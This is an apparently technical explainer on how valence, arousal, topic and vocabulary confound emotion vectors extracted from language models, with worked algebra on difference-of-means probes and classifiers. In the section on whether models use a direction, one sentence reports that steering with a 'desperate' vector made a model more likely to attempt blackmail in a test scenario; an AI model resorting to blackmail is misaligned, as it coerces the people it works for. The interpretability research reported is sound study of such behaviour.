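# Confounds between valence, arousal and topic in emotion representations of language models

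## What an emotion vector is and what it could be measuring

A large language model predicts which words are likely to follow a given stretch of text. In doing so, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers search for information about the text. An emotion vector is a direction in the space of activations, extracted from texts about one emotion and named after it. Researchers check how far a model's activations lie along the vector while the model processes new text, and they add the vector to the activations to see how the output changes. In either use, a vector called "afraid" is informative about fear only if it picks out fear itself, rather than something that merely accompanies fear in the texts used to extract it.

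Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted 171 emotion vectors from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They derived the "afraid" vector from stories the model had written about frightened characters. They then gave the model a message from a user who had taken Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain, and varied only the dose. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), activation along "afraid" rose and activation along "calm" fell as the dose increased to a life-threatening level.

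Fear is the obvious explanation for the vector's rise, but an overdose is also unpleasant, urgent and medical. If the vector mostly measures unpleasantness, it should also rise on a story about a miserable, uneventful afternoon. If it measures intensity, a story about a lottery win might raise it. If it measures medical danger, a dry leaflet on paracetamol poisoning could raise it without describing anyone who is frightened. The fall in "calm" does little to separate these explanations, because calm is both pleasant and quiet, and a move towards either unpleasantness or agitation would lower it.

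### Valence, arousal, topic and vocabulary

Psychologists have names for two of these candidates. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state, word or text is. Arousal is how activated or intense it is, from calm to agitated. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, argued that the two together arrange the ordinary emotion words in a circle. In one of the experiments 36 students sorted 28 words into eight categories, such as pleasure, distress and sleepiness, and Russell computed an angle for each word from the sortings. Pure pleasure sits at 0° and pure arousal at 90°, so the cosine of the angle gives a word's valence and the sine its arousal, each between −1 and 1. Eight of the words come out like this:

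| Word | Angle | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| happy | 7.8° | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| excited | 48.6° | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| tense | 92.8° | −0.05 | 1.00 |
| alarmed | 96.5° | −0.11 | 0.99 |
| miserable | 188.7° | −0.99 | −0.15 |
| sad | 207.5° | −0.89 | −0.46 |
| tired | 267.7° | −0.04 | −1.00 |
| calm | 316.2° | 0.72 | −0.69 |

Arousal is different from how strongly someone feels something. For example, "miserable" is near the unpleasant end of the valence scale but slightly below the middle of the arousal scale.

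"Afraid" and "angry" are close together on the circle, a little past "alarmed" on the unpleasant side. Someone who knew only a text's valence and arousal could therefore easily tell fear from sadness, but could hardly tell fear from anger. Separating fearful texts from happy ones is also an easy test for a vector, because valence and arousal are enough to distinguish them.

The exact angles depend somewhat on the task, but the overall pattern is consistent. Russell placed the same words using two other methods, and each arrangement accounted for 94 or 95% of the variance in the others. *Ousiometrics* compared the circle with word ratings from the late 2010s and found general agreement, except in the aggressive region.

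Topic is what a text is about, such as a death, a job or an illness. It can be separated from emotion fairly easily. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) used short texts that convey grief through a bereavement, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. One topic can also occur with different emotions, as when a funeral is the setting for relief or fury.

Vocabulary, meaning which words a text uses, is distinct from both topic and emotion. A story can be about a fatal illness without using the word "death", and a character can be terrified without the word "scared" appearing. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) points out that if the texts used to build a vector are full of emotion words, evidence that the model represents desperation is equally good evidence for the much weaker claim that it represents the word "desperate" and similar words.

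### Activations, directions and probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each of them, typically a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and every layer reads them, computes something and adds the result back in. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step that layer $\ell$ performs as

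$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

The attention part (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, and the second part (MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention lets the last token before the model's reply carry information about a dose that the user mentioned a sentence earlier. The researchers took their measurement at that token in the Tylenol test.

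A direction in this space is also a list of numbers, with as many entries as an activation. To measure how far an activation $h$ lies along a direction $v$, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products, which gives $h \cdot v$. Dividing this by the lengths of both vectors gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

The simplest way to find a direction for a concept is the difference of means. It needs a set of texts $D^+$ that have the concept and a comparison set $D^-$ that lack it. The documentation of the steering software *EasySteer* (2025) gives the formula, here without its indices for layer and token position:

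$$v = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D^+}[h(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in D^-}[h(x)].$$

The vector $v$ is the average activation on one set minus the average on the other. Subtracting cancels whatever the two sets have in common on average and leaves every difference between them in $v$, including unintended ones.

A probe is a simple function that predicts a label from a model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the usual procedure, which is to run a trained model on labelled texts, collect its activations, and train a small classifier to predict the labels from them. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries of an activation $h$, plus a constant, $w \cdot h + b$, and compares the result with a threshold. An emotion vector $v$ can serve as a probe without further training, with $h \cdot v$ as the score.

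A common measure of a probe's performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a fear probe tested against neutral texts, it is the probability that a randomly chosen fearful text scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends heavily on the comparison texts. A probe that detects only unpleasantness could score 1 as a "fear" probe if the comparison texts are neutral.

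Steering reverses the procedure. While the model runs, one replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and observes how the output changes. Sofroniew and colleagues give $\alpha$ as a fraction of the average length of the residual stream vector at that layer, so a strength of 0.1 adds a vector one tenth as long as a typical activation.

Principal components summarise how a set of vectors varies. The first, PC1, is the direction along which the vectors differ most, PC2 is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. The method uses no emotion labels, so the researcher has to interpret each component afterwards. In Sofroniew and colleagues' analysis of 171 emotion vectors, PC1 ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. Across the 45 emotions with human ratings, position on PC1 correlated with valence at 0.81, and position on PC2 correlated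 with arousal at 0.66.

### The extraction recipe

The method for computing emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 starts with a list of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and a list of 100 topics. The topics are everyday premises, such as a neighbour wanting to install a fence, a student learning that a scholarship application was denied, or a traveller missing an important event because of a delayed flight. The model wrote 12 stories of about a paragraph each for every combination of emotion and topic, which gives 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total. The model was prompted not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily signs, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances.

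The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded the residual stream at each layer. Within each story they averaged over all tokens from the 50th on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They averaged again over the stories for one emotion, and finally subtracted the mean over all the emotions. For a story $s$ with $T_s$ tokens, and $S_e$ the set of stories for emotion $e$:

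$$\bar h(s) = \frac{1}{T_s - 49}\sum_{t=50}^{T_s} h_\ell^{t}(s), \qquad m_e = \frac{1}{1200}\sum_{s \in S_e} \bar h(s), \qquad v_e = m_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} m_{e'}.$$

The researchers then clean each vector by removing the main directions along which activations vary on unemotional text. Most of their results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

After the last subtraction, $v_e$ is a scaled difference of means, equal to 170/171 times the difference between $m_e$ and the average of the other 170 emotions. The comparison set for "afraid" is therefore stories about people feeling other emotions, with no neutral stories. Anything that all emotional stories share cancels out, but valence and arousal remain because the 171 emotions differ in both.

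Every topic appears equally often with every emotion, so topic should cancel out, which is a real strength of the design. However, this only balances the premises of the stories. In one premise, somebody finds their grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop. In the published sample for "desperate", the man is in the shop because his rent cheque has bounced and his phone is already cut off. Those details would be less relevant in a story about a calm customer, so money trouble can vary with the emotion even when the premise is fixed.

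An emotion vector could also reflect shared vocabulary. The samples for "nervous" are not allowed to use that word or its synonyms, but in two of the five published ones a character wipes their palms on their jeans.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors were generally most active in the parts of the stories where a character's emotion shows or a reader could infer it. They take this as a sign that the vectors mainly represent the emotion concept, though they grant that some confounds from the dataset probably remain. The result is evidence against the vectors tracking a story's setting from beginning to end, but it is weaker evidence against them tracking valence or arousal, which presumably peak in the same passages.

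### What counts as a confound

A confound is a property that varies with the one under study, so either could explain the result. For an emotion vector, a confound is any property other than the labeled emotion that differs on average between the texts for that emotion and the comparison texts.

An example from image models shows how far two concepts can merge. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, beards and neckties occur together almost exclusively in pictures of men. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports that the directions extracted for the two pointed nearly the same way, and that steering an image generator towards "necktie" also added moustaches to the faces.

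Topic can have the same effect in text. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a small experiment on ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. It extracted vectors by subtracting an overall mean, much as in the recipe above, once from texts with a natural mix of topics and once from a set in which about 90% of the texts came from a single group of topics. With the skewed set, the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and the cosine similarity between the vectors and the topic direction reached 0.849. These vectors had largely become topic vectors, although they were still labeled with the original concepts.

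How closely emotion vectors track arousal also depends on the texts used to build them. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) repeated the emotion vector recipe on two open-weight models, Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B. The correlation with human valence ratings peaked at 0.83 and 0.76, respectively, close to the figure for Claude. The correlation with arousal was at most 0.21 in either model when Apertus had written the stories, and at least 0.43 when Gemma had. Since changing the stories had this effect in both models, the likely cause is how much the stories vary in arousal.

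Valence and arousal are awkward confounds because they are part of the emotions themselves. Fear is normally unpleasant and involves high arousal, so it makes little sense to require an "afraid" vector to contain no unpleasantness. But it is fair to require that the vector still distinguish fear from anger after controlling for valence and arousal. Topic is a more ordinary confound, because fear need not involve an illness or an unpaid bill.

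### Presence, specificity and use

People who say that a model "represents fear" may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the activations contain enough information to tell whether a text is fearful. A probe that succeeds on new texts supports this, provided the fearful texts don't also differ from the rest in some way that is easier to detect. Its success supports little more because, as Belinkov points out, researchers train the probe separately from the model. The result shows that the activations correlate with a property, but not whether the model uses that property in its predictions.

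A stronger claim is that the direction encodes fear specifically, as opposed to unpleasantness, agitation, danger or a set of words. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records the standard objection to probing, which is that correlations are easy to find and don't guarantee that the state in question is what the system represents. More texts of the same kind won't answer this objection. Testing for specificity requires texts that separate fear from what usually accompanies it, such as angry texts that are as unpleasant and agitated as fearful ones, or calm texts about overdoses.

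Another claim is that the model uses the direction to produce its output. Some philosophers require this kind of use for something to count as a representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criteria, one of which is that the system must use the information to perform its task.

Steering is the usual evidence that a model uses a feature, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) re-examined a published feature of the model Gemma 2 that is active when a question concerns a person, film or place unknown to the model. Strong steering with this feature makes the model decline to answer. But when Che and Li set the feature to values it takes on ordinary questions, the model declined barely more often than before. Strong steering may activate pathways that the model does not ordinarily rely on. Che and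 Li's own tests of whether the model uses a feature keep it within its natural range. In one, they take an input that produces the behaviour, replace the feature's value with its value from a matched input that doesn't, and measure how much of the behaviour disappears.

A model can also use a direction that isn't specific to the emotion it is named after. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering with the "desperate" vector made the model more likely to attempt blackmail in a test scenario. Even if the model relies on that direction in such situations, the effect could come from unpleasant urgency of any kind, and the label would then be wrong.

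None of these claims concerns whether a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues write that their results do not imply subjective experience, and Anthropic repeats this in its summary. A novelist can keep track of a character's terror, and use it to decide what the character does next, without being frightened.

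## Why emotional text mixes valence, arousal and topic

Valence, arousal and topic vary together in emotional text because people's ratings of pleasantness and intensity depend on each other, and because emotions are reactions to particular kinds of events. Both connections are loose, so how strongly the three vary together depends on which texts a researcher uses.

### The V shape in word ratings

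Much of the evidence on valence and arousal comes from word norms, which are lists of words with average ratings from many people. For *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013) asked US residents to rate words on nine-point scales and collected roughly 20 ratings per word on each scale. Participants rated each list on only one scale, so judging "murder" unpleasant was less likely to affect how arousing they rated it.

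Very pleasant and very unpleasant words were both more arousing than neutral ones. Valence and arousal correlated at 0.27 among words with a valence above 6, and at −0.29 among words below 4. Over all the words the correlation was only −0.19, because these opposite trends largely cancel. A straight line explains about 3% of the variation in arousal, while a curve explains 14%.

The cancelling is easier to see in a small example. These ratings are invented:

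| Word | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| torture | 1 | 7 |
| attack | 2 | 8 |
| debt | 3 | 4 |
| drizzle | 4 | 3 |
| chair | 5 | 2 |
| blanket | 6 | 3 |
| picnic | 7 | 5 |
| prize | 8 | 6 |
| triumph | 9 | 7 |

Over all nine words the correlation is −0.09, so valence and arousal look unrelated. Among the four words below 5 it is −0.87, and among the four above 5 it is 0.98. In the extreme case, let $v$ be valence measured from the neutral point, and let arousal be exactly $a = |v|$. If $v$ is symmetric around zero, then

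$$\mathrm{Cov}(v, a) = \mathbb{E}\big[v\,|v|\big] = 0,$$

because every positive value has a negative one to cancel it. But among unpleasant words alone $a = -v$, and the correlation is −1.

A near-zero correlation between valence and arousal across a whole list of emotion words therefore does little to rule out a confound. Fear, anger and desperation are all unpleasant, and more unpleasant emotions also tend to be more arousing. Neutral text is at the bottom of the V-shaped relationship between valence and arousal, where arousal is lowest, so comparing emotional text with neutral text usually also compares higher with lower arousal, whatever the emotion.

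The real V is much shallower than the invented one and has many exceptions. "Sad" had an arousal of only 3.49, and "relaxing" was one of the most pleasant words in the norms. A researcher who wants unpleasant but calm text should be able to find or write it. Some of the shallowness is probably due to noise, since people agree less about arousal than about valence. When Warriner and colleagues split the raters in half, the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.91 for valence but only 0.69 for arousal.

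Mohammad (2018), in *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, got more consistent ratings by showing people four words at a time and asking which was the most arousing and which the least. The resulting NRC VAD lexicon scores words on valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control something is). Arousal scores from two halves of the ratings correlated at 0.90. The overall correlation between valence and arousal was −0.27, and *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) describes the same V shape in this lexicon.

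*NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) introduced the current version, which has about 55,000 words and phrases. Its instructions to raters state that the arousal task is not about sentiment, and give an example of each combination of sentiment and arousal: "flower" is positive and inactive, "party" positive and active, "murderer" negative and active, and "negligent" negative and inactive.

Over the words they share, the 2018 lexicon and the Warriner norms correlate at 0.81 for valence but only 0.62 for arousal, possibly because Warriner's participants rated how they felt while reading a word, whereas the NRC raters judged what the word is associated with. A vector could therefore match one set of "human arousal ratings" noticeably better than another. The relationship between valence and arousal also varies by language. In the norms from *Mexican Spanish adaptation for the Affective Norms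 for English Words (ANEW)*, arousal fell steeply as valence rose among negative words and kept falling slightly among positive ones, instead of rising to form the right arm of the V.

### The V shape in felt emotion

Feelings show a weaker and less regular version of the pattern. *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience* (Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2013) compared several possible relations, including independence, a straight line and a V, across eight data sets. A V with unequal arms fitted best in seven of them, but its strength varied a lot. Valence explained 34% of the variation in arousal in the average ratings of 956 photographs, 8% when students recalled a recent emotion, and about 1% when people reported their feelings at random moments of the day. Individuals also differed so much that nearly any relation appeared in somebody's answers.

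The exception is the most informative of the eight for anyone assembling a set of texts. It used 16 photographs chosen to cover every combination of valence and arousal. The V disappeared, and a slightly rising straight line fitted best. This suggests that a good part of the V in any set of ratings can come from the choice of items. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nine abstract paintings chosen in the same way still produced a V, though a very weak one in which valence explained 3% of the variation.

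A later and much larger study found no symmetric V-shaped relationship. Yik, Mues and colleagues (2023), in *On the relationship between valence and arousal in samples across the globe*, asked 8,590 students in 33 societies to recall their clearest moment from the previous day. Arousal rose with pleasant feelings but not with unpleasant ones. Valence explained 5% of the variation in arousal in Finland and 43% in Beijing. Word norms are probably the closer guide to what a language model learns, since it learns from text, but there is clearly no fixed rule for correcting for arousal based on valence alone.

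### Why emotions come with topics

Grief is a response to loss, fear to a threat, and guilt to one's own wrongdoing, so text about an emotion usually describes the kind of event that causes it. Sofroniew and colleagues, for example, checked their emotion vectors with prompts that describe such situations. In the prompt for "sad", the user's dog has died that morning. In the prompt for "afraid", someone is breaking into the user's apartment, and in the prompt for "desperate", the user has no job, no savings and an eviction notice. The matching vectors responded strongly, although the prompts don't name the emotions. But vectors for the topics of bereavement, crime and money trouble would also respond strongly to these prompts.

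Topics also differ in valence and arousal. In the Warriner norms, every disease word was below the median for valence and above the median for arousal. "Firefighter" was rated arousing and pleasant, "police officer" arousing and unpleasant, and "librarian" pleasant and very calm. If most of the fear stories in a collection take place in hospitals, the setting alone will make them more unpleasant and more arousing.

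Some of the link between an emotion and its event is part of what the emotion means, so trying to remove the whole link would be a mistake. Someone who has lost nothing, and doesn't believe they have, is not grieving. Other parts of the link are accidents of the sample. Many stories about grief include a funeral, but people can grieve without one. We can tell the two apart by asking whether the emotion could exist without the event.

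A pilot who fails an eyesight test and will never fly again can grieve even though nobody has died, so the meaning of grief includes loss but not death. A "grief" vector that doesn't respond to a story about this pilot is a bereavement vector. One that does respond might still track loss in general. To check this, we would need a story about loss without grief, such as one about a man who is happy to lose a job he hated.

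Fear can similarly occur without danger. Someone with a phobia may be terrified of a house spider while knowing that it is harmless. The spider still seems threatening to them, even against their own judgement. So actual danger just happens to accompany fear in the sample, while apparent threat is probably part of what fear means. The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, because a panic attack can come with no object at all, and whether to call that fear is partly a question about how to use the word.

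Sofroniew and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which there is danger but the speaker isn't frightened. In a second Tylenol prompt, a cheerful user writes that all their pain is gone and asks for help getting more of the drug. The "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg. The researchers interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation rather than the speaker's emotion. That is plausible, but this prompt, like the first, can't rule out that the vector simply tracks danger.

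Some evidence suggests that accidental links end up in the vectors. The same researchers computed which output tokens each vector makes more likely. For "desperate", the top five included "urgent" and "bankrupt". Urgency is arguably part of desperation, but bankruptcy is only one of its many possible causes.

Balancing the topics doesn't fully solve this, as the pawn-shop story for "desperate" illustrated. According to *AIPsy-Affect*, financial betrayal can lead to rage, grief or terror, but the event is different for each emotion. Rage follows a theft by a trusted person, grief follows a lost inheritance, and terror follows a threat to a child's future. To keep the event fixed as well, a writer would need characters who react differently to it, for example two sisters who hear the same will, one furious and the other relieved.

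### Three kinds of labelled text

Different sources of emotional text have different confounds. GoEmotions is a collection of Reddit comments that human readers labeled by emotion. People wrote the comments for their own reasons, so the language is natural, but nobody balanced the topics across emotions. If the angry comments come mostly from arguments about politics and the grateful ones from requests for advice, an "anger" vector will partly represent politics. The comments are also short, so a single emotion word can make up much of the text, and readers may have chosen the label because of that word.

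Register (how formal or casual the language is) is another confound. Online anger often comes with swearing, and a swear word is angry, arousing and informal at once. Register can also affect vectors derived from other kinds of text. Claude's emotion vectors come from stories, yet a swear word is among the five tokens that the "angry" vector promotes most, and the "calm" vector suppresses the same word.

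For crowd-enVENT, contributors described events in which they had felt a particular emotion. The label therefore comes from the person who felt the emotion, and the texts are more uniform in register because most are personal accounts. Topic is likely to be a bigger problem than on Reddit, because contributors had to describe an event. People will tend to pick typical and memorable events, such as a death in the family for sadness, and memorable events are probably more intense than average. Many of the descriptions also use emotion words, and *AIPsy-Affect* took 90 of them as its examples of text rich in such words.

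Stories that a model writes on request seem to avoid most of these problems, because the researcher can ask for every emotion on every topic and forbid obvious emotion words. *AIPsy-Affect* groups such stories with GoEmotions and crowd-enVENT as text whose wording signals the emotion. That seems too strong for the Claude stories, since direct synonyms were banned, though more loosely related words could still appear.

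A more serious problem is that banning emotion words may strengthen one confound while removing another. The prompt in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, which is similar to the one for Claude, requires the emotion to be clear to the reader. A model that has to make fear clear without naming it will tend to use conventional signs, like a pounding heart or footsteps in an empty car park. A pounding heart is a sign of arousal, and it would suit rage or excitement just as well.

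Sofroniew and colleagues checked the stories for 30 of the emotions by reading a random sample of ten for each. This can confirm that the stories express the intended emotion, but it can't rule out that other features vary with the emotion. They caution, in a remark that *AIPsy-Affect* quotes, that probes derived from such stories may lean towards stereotyped or explicit expressions of emotion.

Emotional stories may also be more vivid than the neutral text that researchers compare them with. To test for this, *AIPsy-Affect* includes 48 vivid passages with no human stakes, on subjects such as a lathe machining brass. A probe that responds to these as strongly as to emotional scenes is detecting vivid description.

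### The same recipe with two collections of stories

How much does the choice of stories matter in practice? The most direct evidence is the experiment in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*. Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B each wrote nine stories for each of 171 emotions, which gave two collections of 1,539 stories. Each model then read both collections. The researchers extracted vectors at every layer, cleaned them with 40 neutral stories, and compared PC1 with valence and PC2 with arousal, using the 2018 NRC ratings. These are the highest correlations at any layer:

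| Model that read the stories | Model that wrote them | PC1 and valence | PC2 and arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.43 |

Apertus-8B did much worse on its own stories than on Gemma's, so the gap in arousal isn't explained by each model doing best on its own writing. A weak arousal axis in a new model could also be due to the stories rather than the model.

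By contrast, the layers at which valence appears depend mainly on the model reading the text. In Apertus-8B, PC1 correlates only weakly with valence for most of the first half of the network, then becomes strongly correlated with it at around layers 20 to 22. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation peaks between layers 13 and 16 and drops to about 0.13 at layer 17. Each model shows the same pattern on both collections.

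The researchers suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in narrative intensity and in bodily signs of arousal. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not analyse the stories' content, and other explanations are possible. Apertus's stories are longer than Gemma's, averaging about 215 words against 144, and range from 65 to 665 words. The averaging here includes every token in a story, whereas the Claude recipe skips the opening ones, so longer stories may contribute more scene-setting and dilute the emotion.

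With nine stories per emotion instead of the 1,200 used for Claude, the random error in an emotion's average is more than eleven times as large, if stories vary independently. Valence differences are large enough to detect despite this error, but arousal differences may not be, especially in the more uneven collection. Nine stories can cover at most nine of the 100 topics, so emotions and topics are no longer balanced as they are in the Claude recipe, and some of the variation between these vectors is presumably due to topic.

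Alternatively, Gemma's stories may be clearer in general. They gave slightly higher valence correlations in both models, and the positive and negative emotions formed tighter groups. If the stories are clearer, arousal may have gained more only because it had more room to improve.

In Claude, arousal is spread over PC2 and PC3 in proportions that depend on the layer, so a low correlation with PC2 doesn't show that arousal is missing. It could be in a component that nobody checked. Taking the highest correlation from 31 or 40 layers also biases the result upward, so the figures of about 0.2 for Apertus's stories are weak evidence that PC2 tracks arousal at all. The 0.66 for Claude is not quite comparable, since it is based on 45 emotions and a different set of human ratings.

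The code and stories are public, so much of this would be easy to check. People or another model could rate the arousal of each story without seeing its label. If Gemma's "outraged" and "calm" stories differ more in arousal than Apertus's, that would support the researchers' explanation. If they differ equally, length and noise would be better explanations, and the next step would be to have Apertus write more and shorter stories for each emotion.

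## How the confound enters the vector

Simple algebra shows how much of a confound ends up in an emotion vector, provided that an activation is roughly a sum of separate parts. For a text $x$ with topic $t$ and emotion $e$, write

$$h(x) = \mu + V(x)\,a_V + A(x)\,a_A + \tau_t + u_e + \varepsilon(x).$$

The vector $\mu$ is common to all texts. $V(x)$ and $A(x)$ are the text's valence and arousal, and $a_V$ and $a_A$ are the directions along which the model represents them. The vector $\tau_t$ is the topic's contribution, $u_e$ is what the emotion specifically contributes beyond valence and arousal, and the remaining term is noise. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) calls an equation like this a forward model, because it describes how hidden factors produce the measurements. The paper is about brain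 recordings, but the same algebra applies here.

Now average over all the texts for one emotion and subtract the average over all texts. The common part $\mu$ cancels, which leaves

$$v_e = (\bar V_e - \bar V)\,a_V + (\bar A_e - \bar A)\,a_A + \sum_t (p_{t|e} - p_t)\,\tau_t + (u_e - \bar u) + (\bar\varepsilon_e - \bar\varepsilon),$$

where $p_{t|e}$ is the share of the emotion's texts that are about topic $t$, and $p_t$ is that topic's share of all texts. So each part enters the vector with a weight equal to the gap between the emotion's texts and the average text. Only the noise term shrinks as the collection grows. Ten times as many texts of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the same mixture.

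How much each part contributes to the vector depends on its length as well as its weight. If the model represents topics much more strongly than emotions, a small imbalance in topic can outweigh a large difference in emotion.

The average text also depends on which emotions are on the list. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the Claude recipe on Gemma-2-27B and found that 93 of the 171 emotions fell on the unpleasant half of the valence axis. Using a comparison with human ratings, Hollowell traced this tilt to the word list rather than the model. Adding twenty pleasant words to the list would change the valence part of every vector, including the one for "afraid", even if the frightened stories stayed the same.

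### Two emotions and two topics

Suppose a collection contains only fear and anger, and only hospitals and offices. Of the fearful texts, 80% take place in a hospital and 20% in an office. For the angry texts the shares are reversed. The topic part of the difference between the two averages is then

$$(0.8\,\tau_H + 0.2\,\tau_O) - (0.2\,\tau_H + 0.8\,\tau_O) = 0.6\,(\tau_H - \tau_O).$$

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, one for emotion and one for topic. Fear adds 1 to the emotion coordinate and a hospital setting adds 5 to the topic coordinate, while anger and office settings add nothing.

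| Share of hospital texts | Average for fear | Average for anger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of fear, 20% of anger | (1, 4) | (0, 1) | (1, 3) |
| 50% of both | (1, 2.5) | (0, 2.5) | (1, 0) |

In the skewed collection, the "fear" vector is (1, 3), which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the topic axis. Used as a probe, it scores an angry text set in a hospital at 15 and a fearful text set in an office at 1. In the balanced collection, the topic term is zero.

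The topic cancels whenever its share is the same for both emotions, even if 80% of the texts for each are set in hospitals. Matching texts one by one guarantees equal shares. *CG-Probes* (2026), which grades patients' questions, points out that two classes sampled independently can differ in topic, so their mean difference may reflect topic. It therefore pairs each question with a higher-grade version on the same topic.

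### What balancing leaves in the vector

The vector that fear contributes surely depends to some extent on the topic. In a hospital story, for example, changing the emotion also changes the events, as in the pawn-shop story. The additive model assumes that fear contributes the same vector everywhere, so we add an interaction term $\kappa_{e,t}$, one vector for each combination of emotion and topic.

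Suppose the example has a third coordinate for medical threat, and fearful hospital texts add 4 to it. The balanced difference between fear and anger is then (1, 0, 2). A dry text about scan results at (0, 5, 4) scores 8 on this vector, while a fearful office text still scores 1. Balancing removes the topic itself from the vector but leaves in the events that accompany fear in that topic.

Using more topics reduces the effect of interactions that occur in only a few of them. In a set of 100 topics, an interaction that occurs in only one has a weight of 1/100. But if the fear texts contain threatening news in most topics, the average interaction stays large, and balancing cannot separate it from $u_e$.

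Vocabulary can confound the vector in the same way. If frightened characters tremble in every setting, words for trembling will appear in fear stories on every topic. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how well such words identify an emotion, using stories that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote about 12 emotions and 100 topics without naming the emotions. Averages of static word vectors, which represent each word the same way in every context, distinguished each emotion from the others on topics held out from training, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88. The topic can't explain this result, so the words alone must carry much of the information about the emotion.

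The same collection was planned to be balanced, but the filter discarded 493 of the 1,300 generated texts, nearly all because they named an emotion. This left between 41 and 91 of the planned 100 stories per emotion, so the emotions no longer cover exactly the same topics.

Valence and arousal also remain in the vector, because they belong to the emotion and not to the topic. Their weights depend on which emotion we subtract. With the values from Russell's circle, "alarmed" minus "sad" would contain 0.78 units of pleasantness and 1.45 of arousal, even though alarm is slightly unpleasant. If we subtract "tense" instead, both weights are close to zero.

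This suggests comparing each emotion with its nearest neighbour. However, fear minus anger contains $u_{\text{fear}} - u_{\text{anger}}$, so a text can score high because it is fearful or because it is unusually free of anger. Any specific feature that fear and anger share, such as a perceived wrong or threat, also partly cancels.

### Difference of means or trained classifier?

A difference of means uses only the averages of the two sets. A trained classifier also takes into account how much the texts vary around them. The simplest version to analyse is linear discriminant analysis, whose weights are

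$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the two averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each class. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which looked for directions that separate true statements from false ones, proves that logistic regression, a very common type of probe, finds the same direction given unlimited data and equal covariance in both classes. If the coordinates vary independently within each class, the formula simply divides each difference by its variance. A small difference with little variation can outweigh a large but erratic one.

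Now we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each coordinate in the two-coordinate example. The next table gives both directions, with the classifier's weights rescaled so that its emotion weight is 1.

| Hospital share, fear / anger | Difference of means | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 80% / 20% | (1, 3) | (1, 0.18) |
| 95% / 5% | (1, 4.5) | (1, 0.78) |
| 100% / 0% | (1, 5) | (1, 5) |

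At 80/20 the classifier does much better because each emotion's texts include both topics. The topic coordinate therefore varies a lot within each class, and the classifier gives it less weight. At 100/0 the topic predicts the label perfectly, and the classifier loses this advantage. The result also depends on the noise in the emotion coordinate. If that noise had a standard deviation of 2, the 80/20 classifier would be (1, 2.8), because topic would then predict the label more reliably than emotion.

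Discounting a noisy direction can also make a classifier's weights misleading. Haufe and colleagues give an example with two measurement channels, in which the class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only channel 1 differs between the classes. But noise in the two channels is correlated, with covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The best classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). It puts twice as much weight on the channel with no information about the class as on the other channel, because the first helps cancel noise in the second. This raises the correlation with the class label from 0.83 to 0.92.

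In emotional text, channel 2 might be formality, equally common in fearful and angry texts. A large weight on formality would then improve the probe, but it wouldn't mean that fearful texts are more formal than angry ones. Multiplying the weights by $\Sigma$ recovers the difference of means, which is correctly zero in channel 2.

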